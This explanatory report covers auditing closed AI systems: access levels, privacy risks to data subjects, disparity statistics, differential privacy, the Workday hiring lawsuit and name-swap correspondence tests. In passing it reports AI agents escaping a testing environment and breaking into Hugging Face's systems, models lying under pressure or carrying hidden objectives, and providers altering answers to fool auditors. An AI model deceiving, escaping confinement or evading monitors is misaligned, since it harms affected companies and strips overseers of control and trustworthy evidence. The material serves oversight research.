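# Auditing closed AI models from outputs, training data and documents while protecting privacy

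## Who audits a closed system, and whose data is at risk

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system against a stated standard, such as a discrimination law or a company's claims about its product. The provider is the company that builds and controls the model, and the auditor is an outside person or organization. When the provider keeps the model closed, the auditor has to rely on the system's outputs, traces of training data in those outputs, records of real people, and whatever the provider publishes. Some of this evidence is personal information, so an audit meant to protect people can also put their privacy at risk.

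The federal lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* has run into both problems. Workday sells recruitment software with AI features that rate how well an application matches a job. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using the tools and received only rejections, some within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies wrongdoing, saying that its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

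To test the racial claim, an outsider needs to know the race of a large number of applicants and what the tool recommended for each. The plaintiffs asked for Workday's own bias tests and for its customers' applicant data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that a magistrate judge refused both requests on May 29, 2026. Attorney-client privilege covered the bias tests, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not control the applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain it from customers on demand. Meanwhile, some of the third parties the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were telling them to ask Workday. The district judge let the ruling stand on June 24, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from the defence firm Houston Harbaugh.

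The plaintiffs obtained some data by other means, but it was incomplete. In a November filing, Workday argued that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data contained no ages (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). A hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is due on March 9, 2027.

### The parties

Workday is the provider here. Its customers are the employers, who buy the system, switch on its features and make the hiring decisions. The applicants are data subjects, people whose data appears in the training data, the usage logs or the test records. The plaintiffs' expert acts as an auditor, and a court decides what the expert may see.

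Regulators set the standard and sometimes order the audit. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal employment discrimination law. In New York City, Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The rules of the city's consumer and worker protection department (DCWP, 2023) specify what the audit must calculate. The employer can commission the audit, so the auditor's independence matters. *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* disqualifies any auditor who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or who has a job at, or a material financial interest in, the employer or the vendor.

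How much an auditor can see usually depends on who the auditor is. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) associates full access with internal teams, partial access with trusted third parties, and access to only inputs and outputs with outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users. Regulators fall between partial and full access.

### Levels of access

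The usual vocabulary comes from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define four levels:

- Black-box access: the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also gets some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.
- White-box access: the auditor can examine the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its internal activity, and can fine-tune it, meaning train it further.
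- Outside-the-box access: the auditor gets information about the system, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the first three kinds of access are cumulative. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor could read every training document and still have no way to query the model. Outsiders often get only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion.

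"Grey-box" has a second meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the access a company has when it deploys someone else's model, with logs, prompts and configuration but not the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies logs as outside-the-box access. An audit report that describes access as grey-box should therefore list what the auditor received.

The term "black-box" is also loose, in a way that matters more for privacy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, suggests that input and output data may be enough to examine an application for unlawful discrimination. Its *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) calls this black-box access. How far such access suffices for other questions is disputed. An auditor can get the data by writing inputs and sending them to the system,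 which need not involve any real applicant, or by obtaining records of past decisions about real people, as the Mobley plaintiffs wanted to do.

### Trade secrets and personal privacy

Providers who refuse access may cite both commercial secrecy and privacy, which NTIA treats as separate concerns. Access can put a company's trade secrets and its controls against misuse at risk. It can also reveal sensitive data about individuals, for example when an auditor needs loan applicants' records to check a lending model for discrimination.

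Trade secrets and personal privacy therefore need different protections. A query interface that returns outputs without revealing the weights protects the provider, but not a loan applicant whose file the auditor holds. Removing names from the file helps the applicant but doesn't protect the provider's trade secrets. The provider can waive its own secrecy, but it can't waive an applicant's privacy for her.

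In 2025 Workday argued that it did not own the applicant data and that producing it might violate privacy laws, according to the Northern District of California's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). The 2026 ruling was based on ownership and control. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that the contract gave customers all rights in their content, and Favro's *AI Governance* adds that customers could go to court to block disclosure. The plaintiffs had also asked for applicants' names, but the judge dismissed that request as moot because they had conceded elsewhere that they did not need them. Leaving out the names avoided a sizeable part of the privacy problem, but the plaintiffs still did not get the data.

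### Three groups of data subjects

*People in the training data.* A model may learn from records of people who never dealt with the provider and don't know it used their records. In hiring, they are often an employer's current staff. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor pymetrics trained each client's model on how at least 50 of the client's staff played a set of games. An audit threatens the privacy of people in the training data if it shows that a particular person's record was included, or gets the model to output what it memorised about them.

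People whose use of the system is logged, such as chatbot users, have data at risk. Their logs hold whatever they typed, which can include information about other people. For example, a manager who asks for help with a dismissal letter also puts information about the employee in the log.

*People whose records serve as test inputs* are the applicants or borrowers whose files an auditor runs through the model, or whose past results the auditor analyses. The auditor usually needs their protected attributes, which are traits such as race, sex or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Many applicants would rather not give this information, and the provider may never have collected it.

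One person can belong to all three groups. A job applicant's file enters the system's logs, an auditor later uses it as a test record, and if she gets the job, the next version of the model may train on her data.

### Measuring a disparity

Suppose that a hiring model assesses 500 applicants for one job. The figures are invented.

| Group | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
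|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 240 | 60% | 1.00 |
| B | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.75 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the system recommends. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, here 45/60 = 0.75. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, here 15 percentage points.

The ratio and the gap can lead to different conclusions. If the model recommended 6% of group A and 4.5% of group B, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would shrink to 1.5 points. At 95% and 80%, the gap would be 15 points again, but the ratio would rise to 0.84. An auditor who reports only one of them should also give the selection rates.

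Under the EEOC's "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 counts as a practically significant disparity. Bommasani and colleagues, who follow the agency's guidance, also require statistical significance, which they check with a z-test:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) )

Here s_A and s_B are the selection rates, n_A and n_B the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups together (57% in the table). A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. The table gives z = 2.71, so group B's results meet both tests for adverse impact. With a fifth as many applicants and the same rates, z falls to 1.21, and chance could reasonably explain the difference. Auditors therefore want many records, which raises privacy concerns.

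The federal standing of the four-fifths rule is now doubtful. In June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US government, told the EEOC that the guidelines containing the rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department objected that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. The EEOC planned to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. New York City defines the impact ratio separately, and the legal weight of a low ratio does not change how it is calculated.

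### De-identification and how it fails

The most common way to protect test records is to de-identify them by removing names and other direct identifiers. The remaining details may still identify a person. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the Massachusetts governor's hospital record in a file without names by matching postcode, birth date and sex against the public voter roll. These details can identify someone in combination, even though none does alone, because few people share all three.

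Hiring records identify people more easily than hospital records do, since a résumé is close to unique. An employer reading an audit file may need only a job title, a start year and a race to recognise a member of staff. The details that identify a person can also be the ones auditors need to examine. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race. Deleting the college would make him harder to recognise, but it would also remove a detail the model may have used to infer his race.

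Published totals can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose an auditor publishes that the model recommended 45 of 100 applicants from group B, and a month later updates the figure to 45 of 101. Anyone who knows who the added applicant was can tell that the model did not recommend her.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses this last problem. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change a published result, and the usual way to meet it is to add random noise. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and publishes a result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results,

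Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, any result the audit publishes would have been almost as likely without your record. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's record can raise the probability of any result, to a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. It has to be far below one divided by the number of people, because otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen person's whole file would meet the definition.

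Differential privacy does not prevent readers from learning about a group. If an audit finds that a model rejects most people from group B, readers learn something about every member of group B, including those whose records the auditor never had. An audit could hardly be useful if differential privacy prevented this. Differential privacy also does not hide the raw records from whoever computes the result. Its protection weakens with each publication from the same data, because the epsilons add up.

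Noise reduces accuracy, mostly for small groups. If the count of 45 recommended applicants in group B is published with ε = 0.5, the standard method for counts adds noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε = 2. The noise has about a one in nine chance of adding three or more. That would raise the published count to at least 48 and the impact ratio to at least 0.80, so the job would no longer fall below the four-fifths line. With 10,000 applicants in group B, the same noise would not visibly change the ratio. Minority groups in small applicant pools are therefore the hardest to audit accurately while protecting their privacy.

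### The routes open to an auditor

The routes below differ in what they can establish and in whose data they use, and an auditor can combine them.

| Route | What it can show | Whose data it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Test outputs with invented people | Whether changing a name or another trait changes the output | Nobody's, unless the auditor builds the profiles from real records |
| Test outputs on real records | Selection rates and impact ratios among actual applicants or employees | Those applicants or employees, often including race, sex or disability |
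| Study chat logs or workers' own records | How the system behaves in everyday use | Users, workers and anyone they mention |
| Infer training data from outputs | Whether a record or collection was probably used in training | People in the training data |
| Compute on data that stays with its holder | Statistics on real records, if the holder supplies the right data | The same people, though the auditor receives only results |
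| Read public documents | What the provider claims, and what it leaves out | Usually nobody's, apart from small counts that single people out |
| Inspect the model and internal files | How the system works and how the provider built it | People in the training data, logs and internal tests |

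## Deciding how much access an audit needs

An auditor can rarely get every kind of access to a closed system. Asking for more than the audit question requires makes a refusal more likely and can expose personal records for no benefit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes that auditors decide what to ask for by turning the question into a statistical test, then checking what evidence the test still lacks.

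### From the question to the request

The auditor starts by putting the requirement in numerical form. Let f be the system and g(f) a number that is zero or less when the system complies. For the four-fifths rule,

g(f) = 0.8 − s_B / s_A

where s_A is the selection rate of the most selected group and s_B that of the group at risk. An impact ratio of 0.75 gives g = 0.05, so the system fails.

But the auditor has only a sample of applicants, and the ratio in a sample can differ from the system's true ratio. Someone therefore has to decide what to presume until the evidence shows otherwise, and what rate of false alarms is tolerable. Cen and Alur compare this presumption to a legal one because it settles who bears the burden of proof. The auditor also has to make assumptions about the data, such as that last year's applicants resemble this year's.

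The invented example in the previous section shows how much depends on it. The model recommended 60% of 400 applicants from group A and 45% of 100 from group B, and the z-test showed that the two rates differ. Whether the true ratio is below 0.8 is a harder question. To answer it, the auditor compares group B's rate with four-fifths of group A's:

z = (0.8·s_A − s_B) / √( 0.64·s_A(1 − s_A)/n_A + s_B(1 − s_B)/n_B ) = 0.03 / 0.053 ≈ 0.56

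An auditor who presumes compliance can't report a breach, because z is below the 1.645 needed for a false alarm rate of 5%. An auditor who presumes a breach can't clear the provider either, because the measured ratio is below 0.8. If the rates stayed the same, overturning the presumption of compliance would take about 4,300 applicants instead of 500. The auditor should therefore ask for more outputs and for the race of more applicants, rather than for the model's weights, which would add little.

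Whether auditors presume compliance or noncompliance also affects what companies disclose. New York's rules for Local Law 144 call for enough data to make a bias audit statistically significant, but don't specify which to presume. Cen and Alur point out that if auditors presume compliance, an employer does best by releasing as little data as possible. Under that presumption, an audit of a fair tool might also never reach significance, however much data the employer supplied, because a test can only reject a presumption, not confirm it.

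An auditor can't answer some questions from outputs alone. To learn whether a provider found a disparity and ignored it, for example, the auditor needs to see internal test results and ask staff what they remember.

### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, and give five reasons. Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, responded to each one on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

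A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures, such as a phrase that disables a model's safeguards. O'Neil says she avoids guessing by taking all the historical data that a company or regulator can supply and looking at how the system treated actual people. That works well for detecting discrimination, but it can't reveal how the system would handle inputs that nobody has sent yet. It also requires real people's records, which someone must be willing or obliged to hand over. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* asked for such records and the court refused.

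Two more of the objections are that an auditor with black-box access can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, and learns little about how to fix a fault. O'Neil accepts both points but doesn't see them as flaws. In her view, an auditor decides whether something is going wrong, and engineers find out where. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find only problems that can be fixed.

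They also largely agree that black-box explanations of individual decisions are unreliable. Casper and colleagues want better explanations, partly because people in the EU and some other jurisdictions may have a right to one when an automated decision harms them. O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and would test for harm instead.

The remaining objection is that black-box results can mislead. A system may pass a statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased. O'Neil answers that the reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests. But she doesn't address a second problem, which Casper and colleagues raise. A developer who knows the test can change the system's outputs on the test cases, in which case passing consistently means little.

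Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides asking different questions. O'Neil mostly wants to know how a system treats a group of people, and its outputs are that treatment. Casper and colleagues also want to know about a system's worst behaviour. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule out failures without further assumptions. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor fears that a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently. A thousand even-handed answers would be weak reassurance. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activity would be stronger reassurance. White-box access also lets the auditor fine-tune the model to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer trained away comes back.

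Cen and Alur consider black-box access to the finished model the minimum for any meaningful audit, and would add more access when the question requires it. They argue that training data or code cannot replace black-box access, because the same data and method can produce models that behave quite differently. Such material can still help auditors spot a problem early. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional content. The company didn't detect the effect until 2019, but an auditor who had read the formula might have asked about it sooner.

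They also defend black-box access as a compromise that respects privacy, since the auditor sees neither the training data nor the code. This protects people in the training data fairly well, although researchers have extracted training data through ordinary query interfaces. It doesn't protect the people whose records serve as test inputs.

### Varying access, data and computing power

Until recently, auditors had little evidence on how much each kind of access is worth. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured it by simulating audits. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied three things together:

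- access, from the model's final output inward through its hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation;
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts;
- compute, meaning the size of the probe.

They tested the probe on three tasks. The first was to estimate a classifier's demographic parity gap. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five input features, rewarding the gap in some and penalising it in others so that the gaps varied widely. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries at a time.

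The second task was to catch a dishonest provider. The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers and simulated a provider that sometimes answered a query with the model's output for a different input. They made the switch hard to spot by choosing a similar input on which the model was about equally confident but reached the opposite decision.

The third task was lie detection in four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to detect whether the reply was a lie.

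The table shows the improvement from adding each resource. For the fairness task, this is the fall in the average error of the estimated gap. For the other two tasks, it is the rise in AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More data | Larger probe | More access |
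|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 0.04 to 0.10, with larger probes | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect altered answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes | 0.08 from the raw score, 0.06 from the last hidden layer, almost nothing from the middle one, 0.05 from the first |
| Detect lies | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts | 0.13 from the hidden layer nearest the output, 0.01 or less from each further layer |

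For fairness gaps, the results support O'Neil's position. A gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone and mainly needs enough of them. The benefit of a larger probe may be less relevant to real audits, because an auditor who only calculates two selection rates needs hardly any computing power.

When answers were altered, however, a probe that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. This supports the objection that O'Neil left unanswered. It also weakens Cen and Alur's 2024 claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice, though they did list manipulation as a problem for future work. Even with full access, the gains in the table bring the average AUROC only to about 0.69. Protocols that make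 answers harder to alter, covered in the next section, may help more than access to the hidden layers.

In lie detection, a little internal access helped a lot, and on most models access to the deeper layers added almost nothing more. The value of access varied by model, however. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which white-box lie detectors did only slightly better than black-box ones.

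### The exchange rate and its limits

Goyal and colleagues describe an "exchange rate" between access, data and compute. If two combinations of these give equally good audits, an auditor who can't get one combination can ask for the other. Lie detection comes closest to offering such a trade. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer, and on Mistral more data could make up for it fully. With both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.98. For altered answers, an auditor who saw only the final decisions could not make up for the limited access with more queries.

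This gives a provider and an auditor something to negotiate over. A provider that won't reveal its model's internal activity might allow many more queries instead. The extra queries in the experiment were synthetic, but in a hiring audit extra data often means more applicants' records. A provider that offers those records in place of access protects its own secrets by giving up some of the applicants' privacy.

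The numbers don't transfer directly to real audits. To train the probe, the researchers needed every level of access and many models whose true gaps they already knew, whereas a real auditor usually has one model and doesn't know its true gap. Better methods might do more with the same resources, so the results may understate what is possible. But the trade-off charts overstate the probe's performance, because they show the best of 64 runs, picked by its score on the test data.

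The lie detectors also performed poorly on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. With full access and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie the probe was trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. When a model under pressure chose an answer it wouldn't otherwise give, AUROC fell to about 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data often made this worse, and more access sometimes did too. The probe had probably learned to detect signs that a model was told to lie, which are absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor who reports that a detector found no lies should therefore say what kinds of lie it has caught before.

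The experiment did not cover access to a model's weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues point instead to an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which four teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. The three teams with the weights and training data all found it, and the one team with only query access did not. This is good evidence that deeper access can reveal something that queries miss. But only one team worked without the weights and data, and since the other three had both, we can't tell which of them mattered.

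### Access by agreement in late 2026

No general rule obliges AI companies to give outsiders this kind of access, so auditors have to negotiate for it. In early 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR examined the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Readers of any redacted audit need a statement like this because they can't judge what is missing.

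METR also published the only outside investigation of a serious breach that year. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. Although they worked inside the company, they could not query the main model involved in the breach, and in that respect had less access than the minimum Cen and Alur recommend for every audit.

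The breach strengthened the case for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. On this view, the timing of an auditor's access matters as well as its scope.

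Anthropic went furthest in October, when it gave six METR staff what it calls employee-like access, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Instead, evaluators are to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions. However, it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

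OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. That month the company also published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The programme that followed is narrower than the promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own task, and the terms differ:

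- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
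- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It takes no payment, and OpenAI approves its staff. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.
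- METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire analyses the internal activity of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

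In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the access OpenAI gives its four assessors is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an auditor has overlooked. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may deter the employees with the most to report. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

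Apollo and Transluce secured the right to explain publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. Readers can use this information to judge how far to trust a reassuring result, though it doesn't replace the missing evidence.

The terms are less clear about personal data. Transluce's list of what it may see covers selected models, internal tests, safety documents and many transcripts from training and test runs. It neither mentions nor excludes users' chats, and training transcripts could include real conversations if OpenAI used them. Depending on the task, OpenAI also offers assessors access to monitoring systems and training data, which can hold personal information about anyone. Apollo's questions include how models behave when OpenAI's own staff use them, so it may see employees' records.

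The redaction rights don't resolve this, because they only let the company control what the public reads after the evaluators have seen the material. An evaluator and a provider who want to protect users should agree beforehand whether conversation logs are in scope and whether the provider will de-identify them first. The evaluator may also be able to analyze the logs without seeing them, using methods that a later section describes.

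### Matching questions to access

The table lists the least access that could answer some common audit questions.

| Audit question | Least access likely to answer it | Personal data involved |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing a name or another trait change the output? | Black-box, with invented inputs | None, if the auditor invents the profiles |
| Does the system recommend one group less often than another? | Outputs for enough real applicants, with their protected attributes | Applicants' records |
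| Did the provider alter its answers during the test? | Raw scores and hidden layers, or a protocol that makes altering answers harder | None, if the test inputs are invented |
| Does a language model lie in a known kind of situation? | Many labelled transcripts, preferably with one hidden layer | Users' chats, if the transcripts come from real use |
| Can the model fail badly on some input? | Black-box to find a failure; white-box for stronger assurance that there are few | Usually none |
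| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Probably weights and training data | People in the training data |
| Did the provider know about a problem and ignore it? | Internal test results, documents and interviews with staff | Employees, and anyone named in the files |
| What caused a past incident? | Logs, interviews and the ability to query the model involved | Anyone in the logs |

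## Testing outputs with invented people

An auditor with only black-box access can still run a controlled experiment. The auditor writes two job applications, identical except for one detail, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race, then submits both and compares the outcomes. Neither applicant exists, so the test exposes nobody's records. If the outcomes differ consistently, the cause must be the detail that changed. Real applicants' records rarely allow such a clear conclusion, because real people differ in many ways at once.

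Social scientists have run such correspondence experiments on human decision-makers for at least fifty years, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models* (2024). In the best-known one, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Some later researchers instead change the names and pronouns in real applications, which keeps the content realistic but means the test uses real people's career histories.

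### Choosing the trait and its signal

The auditor can vary an applicant's race only indirectly, by changing something in the application that suggests it. Names are popular because they take up one line and don't indicate qualifications. But they also carry other associations, including social class and region, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) points out. Using many names for each group reduces the risk that one unusual name skews the result.

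The choice of signal can change the conclusion. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three language models. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. They signalled race through a first name, African American dialect, the user's earlier chats, or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". They measured how far each signal shifted the answer to each prompt, and how closely the shifts matched.

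Name lists with few names in common produced almost the same shifts, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation between dialect and the other signals averaged only 0.49. On legal questions, some signals made GPT-5.2 look more favourable to Black users and others made it look less favourable. These results come from advice chats, and hiring software may behave differently. Even so, an auditor who finds no gap with names should try another signal, such as a college or a professional association, before concluding that race makes no difference.

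Age is harder to signal on its own. Moving a graduation date from 2015 to 1990 makes the applicant older, but it also leaves 25 more years to account for. The auditor has to fill them with experience or leave them empty, and either choice changes how qualified the applicant looks.

### Building the pairs

Everything except the signal has to stay the same, including the wording and layout. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave six open models the same invented qualifications in versions that differed in structure and polish. The models' screening decisions were unstable across the versions. If one group's CVs happened to be better written, an auditor could mistake a preference for good writing for racial bias.

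Auditors increasingly use language models to write the profiles, which makes large tests easier to run, but a model that writes a CV for a woman may change her achievements along with her name. To prevent this, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use two stages in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. The first produces CVs with no hint of identity, and the second adds a single identity signal under instructions to leave the qualifications alone. They also recommend writing and scoring the CVs with models from different families, since a model may favour its own style. Their test set includes candidates who don't fit the job, to check whether a signal helps unqualified people as well as whether it hurts qualified ones.

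A test that finds no bias is informative only if it could have detected bias. Studies of CV screening rarely check this, according to *Minimal But Conditional* (2026). Auditors can check by including pairs of CVs that should get different scores, for example by deleting a required licence from one of them. If that doesn't change the score, then getting the same score after changing only the name is little evidence that the model is unbiased.

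*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) varied qualifications and names separately across 210 CVs and 14 job roles. The four language models it tested showed little or no name bias. The answer format mattered more than the candidate's name. Numerical scores generally separated stronger candidates from weaker ones better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When a model compared two candidates side by side, its choice depended on the order in which they appeared, so an auditor who has to use such comparisons should run each pair in both orders.

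### Repeating identical queries

The same CV can get a different score each time someone submits it, and an auditor who sends each version only once can't separate this random variation from bias. The campaign group Privacy International measured the variation on two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026, and published the results in July as Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*

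The group signed up for free trials as an employer and posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members played the applicants. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that each had two CVs, one they wrote themselves and one that ChatGPT wrote from their employment history and the job listing. In the first phase, these four CVs were used for about 60 applications per platform. Each CV went once to each of the ten listings for its role, and each human-written CV also went ten times to a single listing.

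This was a test of consistency. No protected attribute varied, so the results can't show whether either platform discriminates. The applicants were real staff members rather than invented people, and they tested the software using CVs that contained their true details.

Talenteria scored the legal officer's own CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was steadier on the technologist's own CV, giving 28% to eight of ten identical applications, but it gave the ChatGPT version both 55% and 78%. In a second phase, the group set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. That threshold falls within the range of scores for the legal officer's CV, so the variation could decide whether the legal officer got an interview. The filter also rejected two technologist applications with a score of 2.83 but not others with the same score. In 16 sessions with scripted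 answers, Talenteria's AI interviewer gave the legal officer scores from 4.9 to 6.0.

Both platforms scored the ChatGPT CVs higher, even though these contained unfilled placeholders for a degree or subject. Privacy International's largest reported difference for Talenteria, 3.67 points, is between the best-scoring AI-written CV and the worst-scoring human-written one, so it overstates the typical advantage. Talenteria (2026) replied that a CV tailored to the job description contains more matching terms. The test can't show whether this fully explains the higher scores, because ChatGPT could copy from the job listing and the staff members wrote minimal CVs.

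Talenteria accepted that its scores may vary somewhat, but said the product had changed since the test. It had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5, and it releases a new version about once a month. Manatal didn't respond. An auditor testing a product that changes this often should record the date of every query and submit both halves of each pair close together, so that an update doesn't affect one group more than the other.

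Suppose repeated scores for one CV have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7, so a one-point difference within a pair would not be unusual. If the auditor submits each version ten times and compares the averages, that standard deviation falls to about 0.2. To find out whether the result holds for other jobs or names, the auditor needs more pairs rather than more repetitions.

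Repeated queries also help detect unfairness that doesn't show up in averages. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) documents that changing only the name can raise the scores of some CVs and lower those of others. The average gap may then be zero even though individual applicants' results depend on their names. To detect this, the auditor can check whether scores differ more between versions of a CV with different names than between identical submissions of it.

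### Computing the gap

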